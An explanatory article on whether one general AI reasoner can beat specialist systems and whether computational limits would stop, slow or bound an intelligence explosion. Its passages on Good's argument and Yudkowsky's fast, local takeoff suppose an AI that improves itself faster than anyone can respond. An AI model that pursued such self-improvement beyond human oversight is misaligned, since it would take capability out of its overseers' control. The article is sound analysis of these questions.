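# General and Specialised Intelligence, the Physical Limits of Computation, and the Intelligence Explosion

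## What the two questions ask and how they are connected

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence is the ability of one system to learn or solve tasks in many unrelated fields. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving its own ability to improve AI. One dispute is whether a single general-purpose system can match or beat specialised systems, working alone or in a network, at every task. Another is whether limits on computation would stop an intelligence explosion, slow it or only limit how far it could go.

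Stopping, slowing and bounding an intelligence explosion are very different outcomes. If the explosion is stopped, it ends before AI gets far past human ability. If it is slowed, it might take decades rather than the months its proponents expect. If it is bounded, it can still begin with a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days to a few years, and level off only afterwards.

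### General reasoners, specialists and networks

A general reasoner is a single system that can learn or solve tasks in many unrelated fields without being redesigned for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a recent example, writes programs, drafts letters and works through mathematics. In September 2026 it ranked first on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, although the group's *AI software progress* reports that it did not lead in software engineering.

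A specialist is a system designed or trained for one narrow family of tasks. The standard case is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaFold as its main example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve.

A network of specialists consists of many specialists joined by routing, trade or management so that together they cover many tasks. A hospital is one example. In software, a model router joins several models by sending each request to the one most likely to handle it well. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) lists routing among the uses of its method for predicting which tasks a model will solve.

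The borders between these categories are blurry. A mixture of experts is a model that sends each input to a few of its many internal sub-networks, so it looks like a general reasoner from outside and something like a network from inside. Long before such models existed, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

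### Three readings of "outperforms every specialist"

People who disagree about whether a general reasoner can outperform every specialist often mean different things by it.

Taken literally, the claim covers every logically possible task, and on this every-task reading it is false. A program that stores a random thousand-digit number and prints it on request will beat any reasoner without access to the number at that task, however intelligent the reasoner is. More generally, the no free lunch theorem states that all learning or search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Much depends on how one averages, and Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, contrasts two ways. If every possible output of a problem counts as equally likely, no method is better than any other and the notion of general intelligence collapses.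 If problems are instead treated as programs and weighted by a suitable "universal" distribution, which favours simple programs, some agents are better in general. Critics of the term "artificial general intelligence" often have the every-task reading in mind, but few advocates of general reasoners would defend it.

The equal-resources reading restricts the comparison to tasks people care about and gives both systems the same computation, data and time. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on it when they predict that an AI for folding both proteins and laundry would be worse at folding proteins than a protein specialist. The general reasoner has to divide its resources between tasks, while the specialist can use all its resources on one. The general reasoner may also suffer negative transfer, where training a system on some tasks makes it worse at another. If a general reasoner beats a specialist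 on a benchmark, it may have had far more computation, in which case the win does not refute this argument.

On the acquisition reading, a general reasoner wins if it can learn the task, build a specialist for it, or use an existing one. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually have this reading in mind. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind meant roughly the same thing in December 2025, when he said in reply to the AI researcher Yann LeCun that brains are general because they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

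On this reading, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, want AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond human reach. They also allow an exception to their prediction about proteins and laundry, which is that the broad system might keep up if it recovered specialisation internally, through routing or dedicated sub-models. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much time learning takes and how much computation it takes to build a specialist. It is also unclear whether to credit the reasoner or the network for the resulting capability, since those who locate capability in networks can reply that a reasoner with access to a hundred specialists is itself a network.

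### Breadth and height

Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every computable environment, meaning any situation a computer program could generate. No finite system reaches this ideal. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that if a fixed amount of energy must serve infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. General intelligence requires only competence across many unrelated fields.

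Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans have even that. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, who plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. The example shows that human ability in chess is well below what is possible, but it shows less about breadth, because the same human brain could have learned plumbing or medicine. Capability, the highest level a system can reach, is separate from generality, which is how evenly it handles tasks below that level.

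In 2019 Hernández-Orallo described a general agent as one with similar success over a wide range of tasks. By that definition, a system that fails at every task is perfectly general. The interesting contrast is between an agent that is "second-best" at everything and a savant that excels in one narrow area. Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues developed two measures from this distinction in 2021. In *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard proposed generality as the proper basis for evaluating language models.

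The measures start from a difficulty h for each task, such as the number of items the solver must hold in memory. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at difficulty h that the system solves. Then:

- Capability is the area under that curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(2∫h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ²), which grows as successes scatter towards hard tasks while easier ones go unsolved.
- Generality is 1/S.

Consider three systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. One solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond. Another solves half the tasks at every level. The last fails everything up to 5 and solves everything above it. All three have a capability of 5. Their spreads are 0, 5 and about 7.1, so the one with no gaps below its limit has infinite generality and the other two have 0.2 and about 0.14. (Dhar and colleagues write spread as a variance around the average difficulty solved. Under their version even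 a gapless system scores as less general the further it reaches, which mixes the two quantities again.)

Both numbers depend on the choice of difficulty scale, and a single scale may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, covering abilities, fields of knowledge and features such as the volume of a task, to profile 15 language models. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. In their tests, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, whereas quantitative and logical reasoning were stronger in models that work through long chains of intermediate steps. Abilities can therefore improve at different rates, and a system's overall "intelligence" can increase without every ability improving.

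### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being at all intellectual activities.
2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, that includes machines better than itself.
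4. The better machine is a better designer in turn, so the process repeats.
5. Capability climbs from machine to machine and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good made this argument in two sentences. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition in step 4 is only implicit there, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the link in step 3 from "better than people can design" to "better than itself". Good thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century.

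Step 1 assumes that one machine is good at all intellectual work. Good makes this breadth part of his definition and does not argue for it. Yet the later steps use only one ability, the design of machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses this to restate the argument without relying on a single thing called intelligence. His version needs only an ability that amplifies itself, so that more of it brings a proportionate increase in the power to create systems with still more of it. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities then rise only to the extent that they correlate with it. On this version, a machine specialised in AI design could in principle start an explosion, and the breadth of the result would depend on how far skill at designing AI carries over to medicine, strategy or other fields.

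Steps 3 and 4 also need what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds proportionality plausible, partly because small differences in human design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design.

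Step 4 also assumes that resources do not run out, since turning each new design into a machine takes hardware, energy and time. Good considered cost, but mainly that of the first machine. Good thought a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but that "at double the cost" it might well reach ultraintelligence. In the 1962 essay, the educated machine designs a successor that is larger and "far more economical", so progress becomes cheaper as it continues. Good also considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, and whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, but thought a ceiling unlikely. Chalmers accepts that physics forbids endless improvement, but argues that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.

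### How researchers count computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and is the usual unit for counting computation. The totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten; six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

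Better software lets a model reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. Suppose a developer trains one model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another a year later with five times as much, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If software became three times as efficient in that year, the second run is equivalent to 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old software, a fifteenfold rise in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute grows tenfold in about ten months. If the hardware stopped growing and software somehow kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold rise would take about two years.

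The factor for hardware is much better known than the factor for software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates of efficiency gains, all between roughly three and four times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60 times a year. This range measures how fast the computation needed to match a level some model has already reached is falling, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. Using this range in the calculation above would raise the result from fifteenfold to between 80-fold and 300-fold.

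Ord similarly describes the amount of AI research labour as the computation devoted to it multiplied by the efficiency of the system. This makes it possible to measure Good's loop, in which AI researchers raise efficiency and higher efficiency yields more AI research from the same computers. Ord also notes that an upper limit would bend the growth into an S-curve, but the limit could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

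### The price of breadth

With unlimited computation, a general reasoner could contain every specialist at full strength, so there would be no reason to compare the two at equal resources. With finite computation, a developer has to trade depth for breadth. If 10²⁶ FLOP is divided evenly among a thousand unrelated fields, each receives 10²³, a thousandth of what a specialist could have had with the whole budget. Real fields overlap, which reduces this disadvantage. Training in mathematics may help with physics, and the developer has to train whatever two fields share only once. Negative transfer, in which training in one field harms performance in another, increases the disadvantage again.

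The disadvantage of being general also depends on how far an intelligence explosion can go. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows a thousandfold in about two and a half years. A general reasoner that started with a thousandth of a specialist's compute in each field would then have as much as the specialist had at the start. But the specialist's compute may have grown by the same factor. If so, the specialist keeps its lead only in fields where more compute still improves performance, which excludes games as simple as noughts and crosses.

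## The case that one general reasoner can beat every specialist

People who favour general reasoners mostly rely on the acquisition reading, under which learning a skill or building a specialist counts as a win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, is the best known of them.

### Intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. Optimisation means steering events towards outcomes the system prefers, and one can measure it in bits. A system that reaches the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has achieved ten bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Efficiency is the number of bits divided by the resources spent. "Across domains" means the system must also be able to optimise efficiently in fields its designers did not anticipate.

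Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, optimised powerfully but only on a chessboard. Natural selection works across domains, producing both bees that build hives and beavers that build dams, but it needs millions of live trials. Yudkowsky therefore rates its intelligence at about zero. A person, by contrast, can look at a hive and a dam and design a dam with a honeycomb core.

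A general agent can also beat a specialist by competing outside the specialist's field. If the match had allowed any means, Kasparov could have pushed Deep Blue off the table. A person who would lose a bare-handed fight with a tiger could kill it with poisoned meat. Pushing the computer over doesn't win a chess game, so these examples apply mainly to conflicts without rules. They have little bearing on problems such as protein folding, where there is no opponent.

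### The argument from human history

The main evidence that such breadth is possible is our own species. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* website, starts with the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed.

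Our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so they did not evolve an organ for physics or one for chess. People still learned both, so some set of abilities that evolved for other purposes must work in a very wide range of fields. Yudkowsky also compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. Humans are better at rocketry, surgery and proving theorems, which would be a strange coincidence if each skill had a separate source.

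Some neuroscience also supports this case. Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it. Some blind people navigate by the echoes of clicks they make, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in "visual" cortex. Cannell concludes that the brain learns most of its specialised circuits using one general method. But the rewired cortex gave the ferrets poorer vision than ordinary visual cortex does. Cannell suspects that the crude surgery was the cause, though some inborn specialisation would have the same effect.

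Human history shows that a general learner can enter fields for which nothing prepared it, but not that it will reach the top of each one. The If Anyone Builds It page concedes that people do not reach the top in chess. No one worked out physics alone, either. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, recalls that the economist Robin Hanson attributed the human advantage over chimpanzees to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. If Hanson is right, much of the credit for human success in new fields belongs to networks of people.

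### The inclusion argument

The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they could build something that did. The inclusion argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Take any task that some specialist does well.
2. A general reasoner can learn the skill, build a specialist that has it, or call an existing specialist as a tool.
3. It can judge which of these options, or its own unaided effort, will work best.
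4. Its result is therefore as good as the best option, minus the overhead of choosing, building and communicating.

Suppose a general reasoner scores G on a task by itself, the best specialist it can obtain scores S, and the overhead is c. The reasoner can then score at least max(G, S) − c.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that a system able to increase its own intelligence "can develop new cognitive modules and skills as needed". He distinguished a system's direct reach (what it can do now) from its indirect reach (what it could do after building whatever it lacks).

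The weak points of the argument are in steps 2 and 3. A reasoner cannot obtain a specialist whose advantage is knowing a secret, such as the random thousand-digit number from earlier. It may not have time to build a specialist before it needs the answer. It may also misjudge its own ability and attempt a task it should have handed to a specialist.

Overhead also matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a general model spends 100 units of compute on each task of some kind, and can build a specialist that does the task equally well for 1 unit. Every task it hands over saves 99 units. If building the specialist costs B units, it pays to build once the number of tasks n satisfies

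100n > B + n, or n > B/99.

With B = 10,000, the model should build a specialist if the expected number of tasks is at least 102. If only half its attempts produce a working specialist, it needs two attempts on average, and the threshold rises to 203.

If the model also spends 4 units per task on recognising the job and checking the answer, the threshold rises only from 102 to 106. But each task then takes 5 units to run, while a rival who owns only the specialist needs 1. The general model can avoid most of this overhead by handing over a whole stream of jobs at once and checking a sample. It compares best with its rival when tasks are varied and few of each kind come up, because then nobody, including the rival, can save enough by using a specialist to make up for building it.

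### Does building a specialist concede the point?

One objection is that a general reasoner would build a specialist only if the specialist were better. This is correct when both have equal resources. In the example, the general model builds the specialist because it does the same work with a hundredth of the compute. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* bets that 1,000 differentiated narrow networks will beat one large general system, given equal data, compute and memory, and a real business or military objective.

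The objection refutes the idea that a general reasoner's own step-by-step thinking is the best way to do every task. Defenders of the inclusion argument can give up that idea. They claim that someone with a general reasoner can also get the specialist's performance, while a chess engine alone can't be used to get a protein model. Similarly, people cannot fly unaided, but they have built aircraft that fly faster than falcons.

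The bet also leaves out the work of breaking the objective into 1,000 parts, deciding what each network should learn, and changing the division when the objective changes. A person who does this work is the general reasoner in the system, while software that does it needs much of the breadth that the bettor hoped to do without.

However, the inclusion argument favours a single mind less clearly than its supporters tend to assume. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's third chapter, Bostrom gives the same indirect reach to a fast mind, a qualitatively better mind and a collective of smaller minds, since each could eventually build the others. The same group's *Superintelligence 8* describes an AI that uses its strong research skills to build its own social skills. A network that includes one excellent designer of AI systems could therefore acquire new skills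 much as a general reasoner would. The argument shows that the ability to create new skills is valuable, but a system might have that ability without being broad at first.

### What different fields have in common

The argument so far is that a general reasoner can match specialists by obtaining them. Another argument is that fields overlap, so learning them together takes fewer resources than learning each one separately.

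The If Anyone Builds It page illustrates this with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs to go, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps design the streets of another town.

How much a general learner gains from shared knowledge depends on how much the fields have in common. Suppose basic competence in each of ten fields takes 100 units of training, of which 70 go on things common to all ten, such as logic and language. Ten separate specialists need 1,000 units in total. One general learner learns the common part once, so it needs only 70 + 10 × 30 = 370. If it also gets 1,000 units, it can devote 93 to the particulars of each field, compared with 30 for each specialist. It therefore has an advantage over ten specialists that split the 1,000 units, but not over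 a single specialist that gets them all and can devote 930 to the particulars of its one field. This calculation leaves out negative transfer. The ten specialists could also copy the common part from each other, although they would then look a lot like one general model with ten add-ons.

Nobody knows how much the abilities needed for different tasks overlap. Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the overlap, because they notice the surface differences between sailing a ship and forging an anchor but miss the planning and motor control that both require. Driving a red car and driving a blue car overlap almost completely, while a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses can share almost nothing with one that writes essays. Superhuman Go turned out not to require general intelligence, though some people had predicted that it would.

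### The bitter lesson

Defenders of general reasoners often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method that makes better use of cheaper computers. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep making use of more computation.

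In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

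Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. His first success story is Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, which is also Yudkowsky's standard example of a mind that can do only one thing. By Sutton's argument, specialists lose the advantage they used to get from human expertise, but they can still concentrate all their computation and data on one task. Someone who trains a protein model by pure learning at enormous scale, for example, is following Sutton's advice.

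Arguing from general methods to general systems requires a further claim. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) makes one, quoted in *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article about the essay. It says that generic models that use computation better have tended to overtake domain-specific approaches "eventually", so a specialist could still lead for years. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning but asks over what range of problems.

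Sutton's argument also depends on computation getting cheaper. He says that if the amount of computation available were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Limits on computation would therefore weaken his argument as well as slow an intelligence explosion.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human games and no hand-designed features. After three days of playing against itself it was superhuman, and it later became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of its predecessor's two.

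Yudkowsky took this as evidence in his dispute with Hanson, which began in late 2008 and appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff by one system.) Hanson had argued that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on special-purpose components from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge and was better as a result, and a single laboratory built it without a market of component suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, with no self-improving AI involved.

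Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. The If Anyone Builds It page adds that variants of the same algorithm later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari games. That makes the method more general than Deep Blue's, but the Go network trained in those three days could only play Go.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans in scattered fields, such as algorithms for sorting lists and for linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Experience with software suggests that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, in which the mass of detail matters more than the overall architecture. Hanson thought the best evidence would be the degree of complexity that strong, broad systems turn out to have, and that one capable narrow system provides little evidence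 about that.

Hanson has the stronger argument about what AlphaGo Zero proved, since both sides expected simple tools to solve some narrow tasks. The large language models that followed are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because they do a wide range of things with a comparatively simple architecture. Yudkowsky later said that even less architectural complexity had turned out to be necessary than he had argued in the debate. But these models learn from an enormous body of human writing, so they depend on the accumulated knowledge that Hanson emphasised and that AlphaGo Zero did without.

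### From generality to a fast, local takeoff

If a general reasoner can acquire any skill, it can acquire skill in AI research. If fields share much of their structure, an improvement in the shared part raises the reasoner's performance in many fields at once. Yudkowsky therefore expects a fast, local takeoff, in which one system or project pulls ahead of the rest of the world. Besides generality, such a takeoff requires that improvements enable further improvements, that each round be short, and that the gains stay with the system that made them.

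Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the first of these premises, essentially Chalmers's proportionality thesis, as an open problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The paper borrows a number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. Applied loosely to AI, it gives three cases:

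- **k below 1.** Improvements die out. If performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested, then a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement (using base-10 logarithms), and reinvesting those 6 raises the yield to about 6.000003.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up the economy gradually, and no single system matters much compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky associates this case with Hanson.
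- **k well above 1, with quick returns.** One system improves itself faster than anyone can respond.

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that efforts to increase intelligence bring large returns, because substantial gains in intelligence did not each take ten times as much natural selection as the one before. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains larger or faster, while an AI could.

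How fast an AI improves itself depends on its generation time, the time one system takes to produce its improved successor, as well as on the size of the returns. Nuclear chain reactions work similarly. In the first human-made one, in 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. With the same average and no need for late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting software or renting more servers could have a short generation time, whereas one that needs new chip factories would have to wait for them.

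Hanson most directly disputed the premise that gains stay local. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that the difference lies in how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and that Engelbart's tools helped the researchers but didn't change their brains.

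The success of simple, scalable language models also complicated this picture for Yudkowsky. Their capability rose so far through extra computation, without any self-improvement, that he came to find it more plausible that AI could stay powerful but not superintelligent for a while before an explosion began.

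## The case that specialists will always win their own fields

According to the inclusion argument, a general reasoner can win by building or borrowing a specialist. The opposing case is that a specialist will do its own task better when both systems have equal resources. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, make this case at greatest length in a February 2026 paper. They want researchers to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal, and they start by arguing that no general intelligence exists for AI to imitate.

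### Whether humans are general

People who call humans general tend to mean either that educated adults have abilities that serve many purposes, such as planning, abstract thought and fine motor control, or that people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both descriptions are circular because the standard of generality they apply to humans is itself the range of human activity.

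Proponents of this view argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. They also note that chess programs play better than Magnus Carlsen, and that some animals echolocate far better than any human.

LeCun was blunter on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the reply from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. LeCun said humans are weak at chess because they cannot hold enough positions in memory to search the tree of possible moves level by level.

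Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning, but argued that the brain, like the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses, is roughly a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

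Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, its memory, time and attention are finite. They argue that it can therefore handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

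Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the Turing-machine argument proves little. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also qualify as a Turing machine, and nobody thinks those computers were generally intelligent. Chess and aircraft are better evidence for Hassabis, because people invented both despite the limits that Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise.

### LeCun's count of functions

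LeCun had already tried to show how small the sliver is in a 2019 interview, a clip of which appears as AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the visual cortex receives a million bits, and recognising a pattern means answering yes or no to every possible input. A rule that does this is called a Boolean function. The count runs as follows:

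1. A million bits can take 2^1,000,000 combinations, or about 10^301,030.
2. A function assigns yes or no to each combination separately, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (With only two bits, there would be 4 combinations and 16 functions.)
3. A brain can represent at most one function for each state it can be in. If it has 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and each stores a generous 32 bits, that makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits and at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) functions.

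In the interview, LeCun gave 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but that is the number of input combinations. The number of functions is far larger, which makes his argument stronger. He also gave no figure for the brain, so the ceiling in step 3 is only a rough illustration, but the brain's share of the functions would be negligible under any plausible figure.

However, every physical system can represent only a negligible share of the possible functions. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could represent at most 2^(10⁸⁰) of them. The count therefore can't show that humans are more specialised than machines, or that specialists beat general reasoners. Nearly all the functions it includes are patternless tables of answers, too long for any specialist to store.

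LeCun responds to this sort of objection by saying that people cannot imagine the tasks they are missing. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and treat the unknown motion of its molecules as heat, but that motion might have a strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive. This is possible, but structure usually allows a shorter description, and functions with short descriptions are the ones that a finite learner has some chance of learning.

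A thought experiment from the same interview is better evidence of specialisation. Suppose a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain still receives all the information, but neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and points that are close together in the world now arrive far apart. LeCun is certain that even an infant would never learn to see normally. (The surgeons who rewired the newborn ferrets sent visual signals to an unusual place, but did not shuffle them in this way.)

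If LeCun is right, the visual cortex specialises in scenes where neighbouring points belong together. If the signals reaching it were scrambled, a scientist could still use the fact that neighbouring points tend to light up together to work out the original order, then build a device to restore it. The device would need a table of a million entries of 20 bits each, or 2.5 megabytes. People can therefore get round the limits of a specialised cortex by making tools.

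### Spreading a finite budget

The dilution argument is simpler. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks will do each one worse than a system that concentrates on a few. Goldfeder and colleagues present this as another way of stating the no free lunch theorem and use it against definitions of intelligence that cover every computable environment.

The argument works against those definitions, but few people are trying to build a system that meets them. People have a use for only finitely many tasks, so each task's share stays above zero. Goldfeder and colleagues in effect accept a restriction to useful tasks, since their own goal covers only tasks with "utility" to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. An advocate of general reasoners can adopt the same restriction.

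With finitely many tasks, the specialist still has an advantage, and its size depends on how quickly performance improves with resources. In the earlier case, a general reasoner has a thousandth of a specialist's compute in each field. It makes about 37% more errors than the specialist if every tenfold increase in compute cuts errors by 10%, and eight times as many if every tenfold increase halves them. We cannot tell from the dilution argument alone which rate is closer to the truth.

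Goldfeder and colleagues object to defining AGI by human abilities mainly for a different reason, which is that a human-centred standard is not really general. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* calls this kind of complaint purely terminological, since LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. LeCun concedes much the same in an interview with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he also objects to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that terminology matters when it sets the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe humans are general may settle for copying humans.

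The paper also draws on biology and economics. An organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Market competition also eliminates firms that perform too poorly. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial superintelligence. For example, a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a developer who wants more breadth can buy more computers. This weakens the analogy with organisms, but the developer could still have spent that money on a specialist.

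### Tasks that compete inside one model

Training one model on many tasks can also hurt its performance in ways that more resources would not automatically fix. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Two tasks may require opposite changes to the same parameter, so learning one can make the model worse at the other. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this effect, called negative transfer, as a reason to expect specialists to win.

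A model with a single parameter w shows how two tasks can conflict. Let the error on task A be (w − 1)² and the error on task B be (w + 1)². A specialist in A has no error at w = 1, and a specialist in B has none at w = −1. A shared model minimises the total error at w = 0, where it has an error of 1 on each task. But if the model has two parameters and can distinguish the tasks, it can use one parameter for each and make no error on either.

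Planning raises a different problem. In STRIPS, a standard formal language for planning, a situation is a list of facts that are true or false, and each action changes some of them. Thirty facts allow about a billion situations, and every additional fact doubles the number. In the worst case, finding a plan is intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any realistic computer. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that there is no reason to expect a planner for arbitrary environments to need little computation, whereas a specialist can restrict its environments and goals and exploit their structure.

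LeCun makes a similar point to Manyika using the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s that treated every problem as a search for an answer that passes a test. Its designers had not realised that such a search is usually intractable. LeCun's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶.

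Yet finding the shortest round trip is already a very narrow task, and specialising in it does not remove the difficulty. Specialists are fast when their problems have a structure that makes them easier than the worst case. A general reasoner that recognises this structure can use the same fast method. The only extra computation it needs is for recognising the structure, and worst-case results about arbitrary planning do not establish whether that amount is large or small.

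### What AlphaFold's success proves

The developers of AlphaFold, the paper's main example, designed and trained it specifically for proteins. LeCun also tells Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentions a hope for more generic ones. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised AI to be most valuable where human judgement is poor and accuracy matters, as in statistics with very many variables.

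AlphaFold shows that specialising can work extremely well. To show that a general system would have done worse, someone would have to give one the same compute, data and engineering effort and compare the results.

Goldfeder and colleagues think specialisation is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, because a protein model built with little expert knowledge still benefits from concentrating on proteins.

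### How much the exception concedes

The paper's prediction about folding proteins and laundry makes a large exception for any broad system that "internally recovers specialization". The two-parameter model above recovers specialisation in this way and performs as well as the two specialists. If larger models can do the same, the claim that specialists always win becomes the claim that specialised parts always win, which most advocates of general reasoners could accept. They already claim in their inclusion argument that a general reasoner should contain, build or call specialists.

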